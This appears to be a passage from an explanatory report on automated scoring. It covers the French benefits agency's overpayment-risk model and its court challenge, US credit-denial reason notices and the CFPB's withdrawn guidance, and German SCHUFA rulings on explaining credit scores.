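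The agency published the new model's code on 15 January 2026. Five days later, according to the association's brief, the agency told a court that it was entitled to keep the current version's code secret, without mentioning the new code.

| When | What the agency released | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | A general statement | That a statistical method helped to choose which households to check |
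| March 2023 | Parts of the code of older versions | How the agency had scored people in the past |
| From 2025 | Minutes of its new ethics committee | Some of its reasoning, and figures for lone parents |
| 15 January 2026 | Code, weights and an explanatory note for the new model | How the score now in use works, and why the agency built it that way |
| Undated | Variables and weights of the model from 2018 | How the agency scored people from late 2019 until January 2026 |

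At the end of January 2026 the association was still asking for the variables and weights of the 2018 model.

### The choices the agency defends

The model predicts whether an office has overpaid a household by at least 600 euros in total over at least six months. CNAF gives reasons for most parts of this target. It chose overpayments because households or offices correct 90% of underpayments within two years but only 40% of overpayments. It set the six-month minimum so that inspectors do not pursue errors that would have been resolved without them. CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) records that when members of the ethics committee asked why the score ignores underpayments, the agency repeated these percentages. Once a check begins, inspectors look for both kinds of error, and about a quarter of the money corrected goes to households.

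The 600-euro threshold comes from the previous model. The agency writes that it kept the threshold after analysing alternatives, which it does not name. It acknowledges that inflation has reduced the threshold's real value, so more people may fall within the target. About 11% of households met this definition in the random checks used for the old model, based on an average of the agency's figures by family type. In the checks used for the new model, 18% met the same definition. Reforms to the benefits may account for some of the rise.

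The agency trained the model on 12,000 files from October 2021 to March 2023. These came from its checks on 6,000 households a year, drawn at random whatever their score, so the model does not simply reproduce earlier inspectors' choices about whom to check. Using a random sample is probably the best decision in the whole design, and the national audit court examines the sample every year. But the sample is small. Roughly 1% of it, or some 120 households, had recently changed their self-employed activity. The agency gives that variable a substantial weight and publishes no margin of error for it or any other variable.

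The agency chose logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted variables, because people can read it and it needs little computing power. Staff keep the weights fixed for several years, which prevents the results of the model's own checks from feeding back into it. The note contains no comparison with other methods and no figure for how well the model predicts. The ethics committee heard that in tests between April and July 2025 the new model found more and larger qualifying overpayments than the old one, but the minutes give no numbers. Allegheny's developers published far more about their model's performance. CNAF plans to compare the model in use with a random draw and with a simple rule that picks the households receiving the most money.

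Agency staff kept a sensitive variable only if benefit law could explain a link with overpayments. This rule excluded sex, since no benefit depends on it, and address. It allowed children's ages, because entitlements end at certain birthdays, and disability benefits, which were later dropped for statistical reasons. It would also have allowed nationality, since foreigners face special conditions, but the agency removed it as too sensitive. The agency also removed what it calls behaviour, such as website visits, phone calls and exchanges of documents, along with earlier checks and disputes. Seventeen variables remained. The agency did not publish how including nationality would have changed the ranking, although Allegheny's developers had published this comparison for race.

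The agency has put one kind of claimant behaviour back into its scoring. Since March 2025, the offices have pre-filled income declarations for claimants of RSA and the prime d'activité with data from employers and other bodies, so the agency built a second model, with 11 variables, for the months after this change. The agency weights the two models' scores by how many of the past 24 months fall before and after the change, until the second model takes over completely in March 2027. In the second model, a household's risk score rises sharply if it has corrected the pre-filled income downwards on at least two declarations, by more than 150 euros a month on average, and a specialist unit has not reviewed the corrections.

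The agency told the committee that such corrections are rare and usually mistaken. But the model was trained on files from before the pre-filled forms were introduced, so they contain none. The weight the model gives to corrections must therefore come from a proxy, apparently households that declared less than the payroll data showed. People who forget to declare a wage and people who dispute the official figure may not be equally likely to be wrong.

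### One household's risk

The annex to the note lists an odds ratio for each value of each variable. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio is the number by which a circumstance multiplies those odds when everything else stays the same. In logistic regression the formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

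Here p is the probability of a qualifying overpayment, each x records whether a circumstance applies, and each b is that circumstance's weight. The odds ratio for a circumstance is e raised to the power b.

In this example, a single mother with a 12-year-old earns a little less than the full-time minimum wage and receives 500 euros a month in benefits, of which 200 are prime d'activité. The example uses the odds ratios from the first model and a starting risk of 5% for a household with none of the listed circumstances. The 5% is invented because the annex does not include a starting risk.

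| Circumstance | Odds ratio | Odds so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (assumed) | – | 0.053 | 5% |
| Benefits of 200 to 1,400 euros a month | 1.5 | 0.079 | 7% |
| Prime d'activité of 150 to 250 euros a month | 1.9 | 0.150 | 13% |
| An answer about maintenance payments in quarterly declarations | 1.9 | 0.285 | 22% |
| Income between 0.6 and 1 times the minimum wage | 1.1 | 0.314 | 24% |

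Her odds are about six times the starting odds, but her risk is less than six times the starting 5%, which would be 30%. The gap between the two calculations widens as risks grow, and the agency's own documents don't account for it. According to the note, the correction of pre-filled income multiplies the score by 2.9. That would raise a household's risk from 40% to 116%, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds by 2.9 instead gives a risk of 66%.

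Her final risk would be 11% if the starting risk were 2%, and 40% if it were 10%. The ranking would stay the same, because every household in a given model has the same starting risk. An inspector working down the list would therefore reach her at the same time in either case.

The maintenance variable shows why a list of variable names is not enough to explain the model. The annex gives the same value, 1.9, to households that report maintenance payments and to those that report none. The remaining 45% of the sample, households to which the question does not apply, do not get this value. In practice, the variable seems to identify people who have to fill in quarterly declarations at all, namely claimants of RSA and the prime d'activité. The press kit describes it as the presence of maintenance payments in the quarterly declarations, which most readers would take to mean that a parent who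 receives maintenance has a higher risk.

### The model that offices used until January 2026

CNAF's undated table, *Modèle DMDE 2018*, lists about 40 variables, including several of the kinds the agency has since ruled out. If the person responsible for the file came from outside the European Union, the odds were 1.6 times those for a French citizen. The odds for a lone parent were 1.7 times those for a couple with children. The model also counted returned letters, documents sent online, the share of claimants in the household's area who had low incomes, and legal disputes, which had the highest weight in the table (3.3).

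The model was trained on files from October 2015 to March 2017, so in late 2025 offices were still ranking households with weights that predated reforms to the prime d'activité in 2019 and to housing aid in 2021. How long to keep using a model is also a choice, and a general statement about data mining would not have revealed that this one was out of date.

Parts of the table support the agency. Critics have long objected that disability benefits raise a household's score, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) repeated this in a statement on the court case. For most recipients of the disabled adults' allowance in the sample, the 2018 weight was 0.5, which halved the odds. Weights above 1 applied only to two small groups, together about 1% of households. Publishing a table can settle a dispute like this, but an earlier release would have settled it while the model was still in use.

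One entry in the table puts 788% of households with a birth grant in the target, presumably a slip for 7.88%. The explanatory note at the end also wrongly describes an odds ratio of 1.6 as a probability 1.6 times as high.

### What the code adds to the note

According to the press kit, people can consult the code to see the variables, their weights and how these combine into a score. The note's annex already covers the variables and weights, except for the starting value.

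La Quadrature du Net nevertheless found an age limit that appears only in the code. In the first model, having a student child multiplies a household's odds by 1.5, and having a child with no activity multiplies them by 1.6. The code restricts both to children over 16, but the annex gives no age for either. A father with two schoolchildren aged 15 and 17 could not have worked out from the note which of them counted. A computer cannot apply a vague definition, so the programmers had to write down a limit that the note left out. The association also complains that the note does not explain whether income means that of one person or of the whole household, or whether the agency averages it over a year. It does not report finding the answers in the code.

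The release consists of four programs. One computes the score for the months before pre-filled declarations, one finds the corrections that claimants made, one computes the score for the later months, and one blends the two scores. All four apply a finished model rather than build one. Applying the model requires the weight for benefits above 200 euros, but not the 600-euro target, the 12,000 random checks or the list of variables that staff rejected. If the agency had published only the code, outsiders could have reproduced any household's score exactly without knowing why it had that value.

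### A target that nobody varied

The agency's ethics committee set up a working group on possible discrimination, which met on 4 November 2025. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of that meeting, records a question about what would happen if the target were, for example, 1,000 euros. The reply was that measuring this would require building a whole new model, including selecting the variables, and that the work would be disproportionate. Staff had compared descriptive statistics for the June meeting, found no better threshold and kept 600 euros. This appears to be the analysis of alternatives that the note mentions.

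Testing another target seems to require only modest resources. Obermeyer and colleagues ran this kind of test with three targets. CNAF already had its 12,000 files, including the amounts, and a method that an ordinary laptop can run in seconds. Staff could have kept the 17 variables, recalculated only the weights for a 1,000-euro target and compared the two rankings. This would not have shown which variables the new target would add or remove, but it would have shown roughly how many households near the top changed places.

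This test would be useful because the threshold of 600 euros in six months is easier to reach when benefits are larger. An office has to overpay a household by 100 euros a month to reach it, which is two thirds of the benefits of a family on 150 euros a month but only 7% for a family on 1,400 euros. The agency acknowledges in its annex that larger benefits "mechanically" make an error more likely to exceed the threshold. Benefits above 1,400 euros a month accordingly multiply a household's odds by 1.9 in the first model and 2.9 in the second.

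Some of the weight on large benefits comes from measuring errors in euros. A target of 1,000 euros would probably strengthen this effect, while a target set as a share of benefits, such as a fifth, would weaken it. An agency that wants to recover money has good reason to count in euros, but it still does not know which families that decision places at the top of the list.

### Lone parents and the number of checks

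The working group used lone-parent families as its example. Of these families, 31% had a qualifying overpayment, compared with 18% of all households. Lone-parent families make up about 16% of all households on benefits, a figure inferred from the minutes, which give their share of several groups.

| Group | Share who are lone-parent families |
|---|---|
| All households on benefits (calculated) | about 16% |
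| Households with a qualifying overpayment | 27% |
| Highest 5% of scores, new model for months after pre-filling | 40% |
| Highest 5% of scores, new model for months before pre-filling | 43% |
| Highest 5% of scores, 2018 model | 43% |
| Highest 1% of scores, 2018 model | 49% |

The old model had a variable for lone parents and the new one does not, yet lone parents make up the same share of the highest 5% of scores under both, leaving aside pre-filled declarations. Other variables have the same effect, because lone parents more often combine low and changing earnings with several benefits. The agency attributes their scores to the rules of those benefits rather than to the families themselves.

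A ranking can produce this pattern even if it is accurate. Households reach the top by combining several risks, and a group with a higher average risk will have more members at the top. To test whether the model treats lone parents fairly in this sense, one would check whether inspectors find overpayments as often among lone parents as among other households with the same score. Neither the note nor the minutes report such a comparison. The agency writes in the note that it examined which groups are over-represented among high scores and found the method justified, but it gives no figures by group.

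Who gets checked then depends on how far down the list inspectors go. According to an estimate in the minutes, lone parents would make up about half of those checked if offices took the highest 1% of scores (138,000 households), and 40% to 43% if they took the highest 5% (690,000). Score-based checks fell from about 254,000 in 2021 to 166,000 in 2024, which is close to the 1% case. The agency expects to move staff to score-based checks and go well beyond the highest 1%, now that pre-filled declarations have made many other checks unnecessary.

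The working group treated this as good news, because the checks would be less concentrated on the groups most at risk. Lone parents' share of the checks would fall, but the number who would have to explain their finances to an inspector would rise about fourfold, from 69,000 (half of 138,000) to between 276,000 and 297,000 (40% to 43% of 690,000). Those already near the top of the list would gain nothing, since inspectors would have visited them anyway. In October 2025, a member of the main committee had raised a related point, asking the agency to look also at people whose low scores might spare them any check of this kind.

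### The case before the Conseil d'État

On 15 October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring (case no. 498440). The original application, which the social workers' association ANAS has put online, challenges the agency's refusal to repeal its decision to use the score. The agency had refused by not replying. Ten more organisations had joined by January 2026, including the trade union confederation CGT. La Quadrature du Net reports that the Défenseur des droits, the state ombudsman, sent the court an opinion in October 2025 that also found discrimination.

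The plaintiffs argue that computing the score is already an automated decision, citing the EU court's ruling on the German credit scorer SCHUFA. CNAF answers that inspectors choose whom to check. The working group's minutes offer some support for both positions. In a passage quoted by La Quadrature du Net, they report that inspectors check almost all files with the highest 1% of scores. Yet 37% of files with a score of 0.9 or more under the old model had no check within a year, which the working group took as a sign that decisions were not automatic. The two figures may refer to different groups of files. Some of the unchecked households may also have been ineligible, because offices had to wait 12 or 18 months between score-based checks.

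The plaintiffs base their discrimination claim on a 2008 French law that protects people against worse treatment because of, among other things, their family situation or economic vulnerability. They object to each variable in the newly published annex that raises the score on such a ground. For example, an inactive partner multiplies the odds by 1.3, and a child over 19 multiplies them by 1.5 or 2.1, depending on the model. The agency replies that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. La Quadrature du Net accepts this, but argues that using them to select families for inspection causes harm, while using them to calculate payments does not.

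The agency's fuller defence is that targeting follows the benefit rules. The law allows such criteria where the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate. Most errors arise in benefits that depend on income, so any accurate method will mainly select people with low incomes. The agency adds that households with no income would face more checks if inspectors chose cases at random or by largest payment, because people with nothing to declare make fewer mistakes. This is a serious argument, and it explains most of the individual weights well. It explains less about the amount of benefits, where the fixed 600-euro threshold that the agency chose also matters.

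Both sides rely too much on whether an odds ratio exceeds 1. An odds ratio compares a group with a reference group, which the system's builders choose. In the variable for adults' work, 98% of lone parents fall into a category called "other situations", together with single people and some couples with one earner. The agency made this category the reference, with an odds ratio of 1, and the working group concluded in its minutes that it carries no extra risk. Couples in which both partners work have a ratio of 0.8. If the agency had used them as the reference, "other situations" would have had a ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the variable would have counted against lone parents under the plaintiffs' test, even though every household would have kept the same place on the list. The working group also found the categories hard to follow and recommended that the agency explain or redraw them.

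The claim of indirect discrimination depends on the model's results. According to the brief, an internal CNAF study from October 2025 found that lone mothers, families with children, people on low incomes and households with non-EU nationals were over-represented in the highest 5% of scores under both the old and the new model. Leaving nationality out of the formula had not removed the pattern. In an earlier reply, also on the ANAS website, the plaintiffs argue that targeting lone parents is sex discrimination too.

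The study reached the court after the agency gave it to its ethics committee, on which some of the plaintiffs sit. In its defence, as quoted in the brief, the agency disputed that its own study was reliable or significant. The agency is partly right, because the households with the highest 5% of scores are not the same as those inspectors visit. But inspectors concentrate on the very highest scores, where lone parents made up an even larger share under the old model, so the study is more likely to understate the imbalance among visited households than to overstate it. CNAF has promised to measure who gets checked under the new model, including by nationality, sex and disability, and to share the results with the committee, but it has not promised to publish them.

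The plaintiffs expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling seems to have appeared by early December. Their main claim concerns the 2018 model, whose weights they had not seen when they filed their January brief. As a fallback, they ask the court to strike down the scoring from 1 January 2026. For this second claim, they could use the weights that the agency had published two weeks before the brief.

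## Reasons given to people refused credit in the United States

Under American credit law, a lender can keep its model secret, but it must give each person it refuses the main reasons for the refusal. France's benefits agency, by contrast, published a single table of weights that applies to every household.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, the rules that implement it, require lenders to give reasons for any "adverse action", such as turning down an application, closing an account or refusing to raise a credit limit. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and a notice of adverse action must either include the reasons or explain how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of the regulation, said in *Consumer Financial Protection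 Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the reasons must be specific. A lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or tell applicants that they fell short of a qualifying score.

### What the applicant receives

The regulation includes sample notices. Form C-1, which CustomsMobile reproduces, has spaces for the applicant's name and address, the credit requested and the action taken. Lenders must always complete the next part, which gives the principal reasons for that action. They can tick short items on a checklist or write in a reason of their own. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes some of the items, including "length of employment", "bankruptcy", "no credit file" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

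The CFPB advises in its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders do not have to describe how or why a factor counted, so a notice may read "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". But lenders may name only factors they scored, and may not leave out a principal one even if its connection with repayment is obscure, as in the CFPB's example of "age of automobile".

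Many lenders combine a score with a human review, and they must draw the reasons for a refusal from the stage at which the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band and a loan officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both stages. The credit union that Selbst and Barocas imagined, which sends borderline applicants to an officer, would therefore have to name factors from the score and from the officer's review, but would not have to reveal where the band begins and ends.

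When a lender has used a credit score based on a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the notice to also include that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The Federal Reserve Board added the score to the model notices in 2011. The CFPB warns lenders that the factors behind the score cannot replace the principal reasons for the lender's decision.

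### One scorecard and two first reasons

Models often use far more than four factors, so a lender needs a method for choosing which ones to name. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and select the factors with the largest shortfalls. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. A lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either.

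On a hypothetical scorecard with three factors, applicants need 120 points to pass. One applicant earns 20 points for credit use (how much of their available credit they have drawn), 20 for length of credit history and 10 for income, for a total of 50. The maximums for the three factors, in that order, are 75, 50 and 30, and the averages among all applicants are 25, 45 and 20. Applicants who only just pass average 53, 47 and 21.

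| Points short of | Credit use | Length of history | Income | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum | 55 | 30 | 20 | Credit use |
| The average of all applicants | 5 | 25 | 10 | Length of history |
| The average of those who just passed | 33 | 27 | 11 | Credit use |

Credit use ranks first among the reasons when the lender compares the applicant's points with the maximum, because it carries the most points and few people earn most of them. It ranks last when the lender compares them with the average applicant's, which are only 5 points higher for credit use. Length of credit history then ranks first, since nearly everyone else has a long one.

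Comparing the applicant with the maximum is not one of the two official methods, but here it ranks the factors in the same order as comparing with the average of those who just passed, so a lender could defend it as substantially similar. The two official methods rank the factors differently. Two lenders could therefore use this scorecard, refuse this applicant and follow the commentary exactly, yet one would list credit use first and the other length of history. The applicant might respond to the first notice by paying down a card next month, and to the second by waiting several years.

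A lender that uses three factors might list them all, but if it uses thirty, its method of selecting reasons determines which factors the applicant never hears about. The notice does not include this method, and Barocas and colleagues remark that it is unclear whether lenders use either of the official methods.

More complex models need a further rule because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a 2022 paper on computing reasons for denial, describes how a lender can compare the refused applicant, xᴰ, with a reference point, xᴬ, chosen from the people it would accept. The lender divides the difference in their predicted probabilities of default, p(xᴰ) − p(xᴬ), among the factors by putting the applicant's values into the reference case one at a time and averaging each factor's effect over every possible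 order.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies this calculation to six groups of factors, which takes 2⁶ = 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant. The result is exact, but the formula does not determine which accepted applicants should serve as references. Grouping also hides detail. "Revolving credit" might top the list because the applicant had used most of a credit line, owed a large balance or had a low limit set by another lender.

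### Advice about what to change

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, such as earning $5,000 more, and does not use averages. Some scholars have suggested that such explanations would satisfy American credit law, and others have proposed using them to comply with European data protection law.

Barocas and colleagues think that the two kinds of explanation have different purposes. Principal reasons should tell people what counted most against them, whether or not they can change it. Counterfactual explanations describe the easiest route to approval, so they may omit the factor that counted most. An applicant told only that paying off a card would have helped may never learn that they were refused mainly because of something beyond their control, which is awkward under a law against discrimination.

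Both kinds of explanation rely on the assumption that a factor in the model corresponds to something a person can do. Barocas and colleagues test this on a model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant told that a higher income would help might move to a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment, and be no closer to a loan. An applicant who waits for a raise in their current job improves on both factors, so they need a smaller raise than the advice suggested. If the lender never mentioned length of employment, neither applicant could have known that it mattered. The advice also doesn't account for the rest of a person's life. For example, few people who need the better health insurance that comes with a new job will stay in the old one to improve their chances of getting a loan.

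To find the smallest change that would have led to approval, a computer also needs a common scale for dollars and years. The usual approach looks among all the profiles x′ that the lender would approve for the one with the smallest distance from the applicant's profile x:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / sⱼ

Here sⱼ measures how much factor j typically varies in the training data. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Suppose an applicant could get the loan with either $8,000 more income or one more year of employment. The extra income counts as 1.6 years on the first lender's scale, so the advice is to stay employed for another year. It counts as 0.8 years on the second lender's scale, so the advice is to earn more. Neither scale reflects which change this applicant would find easier, and a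 change that is easy for one person may be impossible for another.

Advice can also fail because of how the model behaves. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who aims for four years but stays for five could hurt their chances. A notice that lists only "length of employment" would not show whether the figure was too low or too high. Lenders also retrain their models, so an applicant who spends a year following the advice may face a different model when they reapply. Barocas and colleagues cite a proposal by Wachter and others that lenders should treat such advice as a promise and grant the loan if the applicant makes the change.

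The lender settles all these questions, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. Lenders choose interest rates as well as whom to accept, so any advice on how to qualify must assume a particular rate. A lender could explain how to qualify for an expensive loan because that loan is more profitable, and the applicant might not realise that a cheaper one required different changes. The researchers see no easy remedy. To tailor its advice, a lender would have to learn about the applicant's health, family and plans, which would invade the applicant's privacy. If it instead listed many ways to qualify, it would gradually reveal the model it wanted to protect.

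This argument rests on constructed examples rather than lenders' records, so it shows that lenders could steer applicants, not that they do. Later theory has not reduced the choice of explanation to a single correct method. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual explanation. Some are short but do not exist for every decision, while others always exist but there can be very many of them.

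### Choices that are not in the applicant's file

Under the commentary, the reasons must relate to factors that the lender scored, which do not include the lender's own decisions. A notice can therefore meet every requirement without mentioning the lender's choices that led to one applicant being refused and another approved.

One of these is the approval threshold. The applicant in the scorecard example has 50 points. If the threshold were 60, ten more points for income would be enough, but if it were 120, even full marks for credit use would leave the applicant 15 points short. A lender that chooses its reasons by comparing the applicant's points with the average for all applicants would give the same reasons in both cases.

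The threshold for refusing credit depends partly on how much loss a lender will accept. If a lender earns g on each repaid loan and loses l on each default, it breaks even when the probability of default is g/(g + l). With a gain of $100 and a loss of $600, that is about 14%. A cautious lender might stop at 10%, while one that wants to win customers might accept 20% and lose money for a time. An applicant with a 12% risk would get a loan from the second lender but not from the first, whose notice would give a reason such as a short credit history and would not mention the 10% limit.

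Credit models are trained to predict default, which lenders can define differently. One lender might count a loan as in default once a payment is 30 days late, another only after 90 days. People who often pay a few weeks late but always pay in full will be rated risky by a model trained on the first definition and much safer by one trained on the second. Both lenders could give the same reason on the notice, "delinquent credit obligations".

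The notice also doesn't describe the people whose data was used to train the model. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records contain little information about repayment by the kinds of applicant it used to turn away. Someone with an unusual work history may get a poor score because the data included few similar people, or because similar people failed to repay. The notice could give "length of employment" as the reason in either case. The French agency avoided a version of this problem by checking households at random, but a lender that approved applicants at random would have to make loans it expected to lose money on.

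A refusal notice therefore lists only a few of the variables the builders chose, and none of their other choices. It need not give the reasons for using those variables or show what would have happened without them.

### Errors, discrimination and advice

Defenders can reply that Congress never meant the notices to explain how a lender designs its model. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB cites court rulings and a 1976 Senate report as evidence that notices are meant to discourage discrimination, help people correct mistakes and teach them how to improve their credit. The Senate also expected notices to increase competition among lenders.

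The strongest argument for giving people reasons for a refusal is that it helps them correct mistakes. Someone whose notice lists a bankruptcy that never happened knows what to dispute without having to understand the threshold or the target. A full account of the model, such as the complete French table of weights, would be less useful for this purpose because it would not show them the error in their file.

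Notices are less suited to exposing discrimination. Judges have reasoned that lenders who must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate, which is plausible but hard to verify. But a single notice doesn't include how the lender treated anyone else. If a lender refuses a Black applicant because of a short credit history and accepts a white applicant whose history is just as short, the refused applicant's notice and credit history may both be accurate. Someone would have to compare the two applicants' files to see the unequal treatment.

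The method used to produce a notice limits how useful it is as guidance. The applicant in the scorecard example would get different advice from two lenders that both followed the rules.

Neither of the CFPB's circulars gives figures on how often people who received a notice corrected an error, uncovered discrimination or later obtained a loan. Measuring this would mean following refused applicants over time, preferably after giving similar people different kinds of notice. Without such a study, the case for these benefits rests mainly on the judgement of courts and legislators, and it is stronger for correcting factual errors than for uncovering discrimination or helping people obtain a loan later.

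### The Bureau's guidance and its withdrawal

In May 2022, the CFPB said that lenders must give accurate reasons for refusing credit even when they use complex models. Lenders could not defend themselves by saying that they did not understand their own model, and they could not use a model that was too opaque for them to give accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB added that software which explains a model after the fact only approximates it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

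The CFPB went further in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). Lenders could not tick the closest item on the sample checklist if it was inaccurate or too vague. If a model turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too broad, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a card company, CompuCredit, had limited customers' credit partly because they used merchants such as pawn shops and night clubs.

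A specific reason in a notice can reveal a choice made by the people who built the model. A customer who reads "purchases at pawn shops" instead of the vaguer "purchasing history" learns that somebody decided to count such purchases, and can object to that decision.

The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, objected that the agency had departed from the law and created uncertainty. The circular is at least in tension with the official commentary, which lets lenders write "length of residence" without further explanation. But the CFPB could point to another official comment, which requires a lender that considers only bank references to write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

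In January 2025, after the circulars, the CFPB published *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a report on its examinations of lenders that use credit scoring models. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) said the report gave the agency's clearest directions yet on several subjects, including how lenders derive reasons from machine learning models.

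Four months later, under new leadership, the agency withdrew both circulars. In its notice of 12 May (Federal Register, 2025), it said that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and left open the possibility of reissuing some documents. The National Consumer Law Center counts 67 withdrawn documents and notes that the agency did not dispute the conclusions of any of them (entry on the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have reissued either circular.

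The act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted, still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, whatever technology they use. State attorneys general and banking regulators can also enforce those requirements. But lenders no longer have the CFPB's worked examples of reasons that are too vague, and they have less reason to fear that the agency will pursue them over a borderline notice.

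The CFPB has since changed other parts of the regulation. A rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test", which could make a lending policy unlawful because of its unequal results even if the lender did not intend them. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, effective 21 July. The CFPB's own summary, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lists no changes to the notices.

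The rule nevertheless makes a notice less useful against discrimination. An applicant might learn from a notice that the lender counts a factor that excludes far more Black applicants than white ones and has no good business justification. The CFPB now says the act gives no claim on that ground alone, although Husch Blackwell stresses that the courts will decide. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged all three changes in federal court on 29 October.

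Another rule, dated 1 May 2026, removed the reasons for denial from the data lenders must report about small-business loans. Those data could have shown whether lenders gave different reasons to different groups, which a business cannot learn from its own notice.

Colorado will require banks to disclose more from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that banks there must tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data it used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that also cover the servicing of existing loans and the collection of debts. Access to all the data would help people find errors that a list of four reasons misses,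 but the applicant with 50 points would still not learn what the pass mark was.

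## Germany's SCHUFA credit score: court rulings and published criteria

People in Germany have mostly sought explanations from SCHUFA, a private company in Wiesbaden that scores creditworthiness but does not lend, whereas in the United States the lender that turns down an applicant has to give the reasons. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the national federation of consumer organisations (vzbv). More than 10,000 companies supply the data, including banks, insurers, phone companies and utilities. People need a SCHUFA report to rent a home, open a bank account, take out a loan or buy a car on finance, according to Logan's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*.

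Two companies therefore make the choices behind a refusal. SCHUFA chooses the outcome to predict, the data, the variables and their weights. The bank or phone company that buys the score sets the threshold and may also use its own information.

### A formula the courts kept secret

In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled against a woman who wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her scores (case VI ZR 156/13). SCHUFA had to tell her which of her data it had used, but could keep the formula as a trade secret. According to Blasek's conference slides (2025), the trade secret covered the statistical values in the calculation, the weight of each element, and the make-up of the comparison groups, meaning the people whose past behaviour SCHUFA used to predict hers. The judges believed the legislature had wanted secrecy to prevail over openness here.

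According to Blasek's slides, a bank that refused a loan or offered a worse one because of a poor SCHUFA score could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA could explain it, but gave only general information about scoring because, in its view, the bank had made the decision. Lenders received one of six industry scores, which together used more than 250 criteria. SCHUFA calculated a separate "base score" for consumers' own use.

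### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the people affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither helped much against SCHUFA as long as only the bank's refusal, and not SCHUFA's score, counted as a decision.

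The EU Court of Justice changed this on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. After being refused a bank loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights. The data protection authority of Hesse, where SCHUFA is based, declined to act against the company, so the applicant sued the state.

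The judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. They reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe that person an explanation, because the lender lacks the information and the agency would have no duty to share it.

Whether a credit score counts as an automated decision now depends on how its buyer uses it. A SCHUFA score is an automated decision if a phone company rejects everyone below a fixed number, but perhaps not if a savings bank's staff also look at payslips and interview the customer. *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, from the think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), objects that agencies therefore cannot control whether their own business is lawful. The boundary is also vague, and a position paper in the German parliament's register of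 lobbyists (Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages) complains that nobody has defined in general terms when a score influences a decision strongly enough to count as one itself.

### What an agency has to explain

The second judgment, C-203/22 of 27 February 2025, is about what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Austria's data protection authority, unlike Hesse's, ordered the agency to explain the logic of its check. A long dispute followed about what the agency had to disclose.

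The EU court ruled that the customer may require the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their personal data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show the customer which of their data the agency used and how. A general description of how credit scoring works would not meet this standard.

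Sending the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges added that an agency cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. They suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

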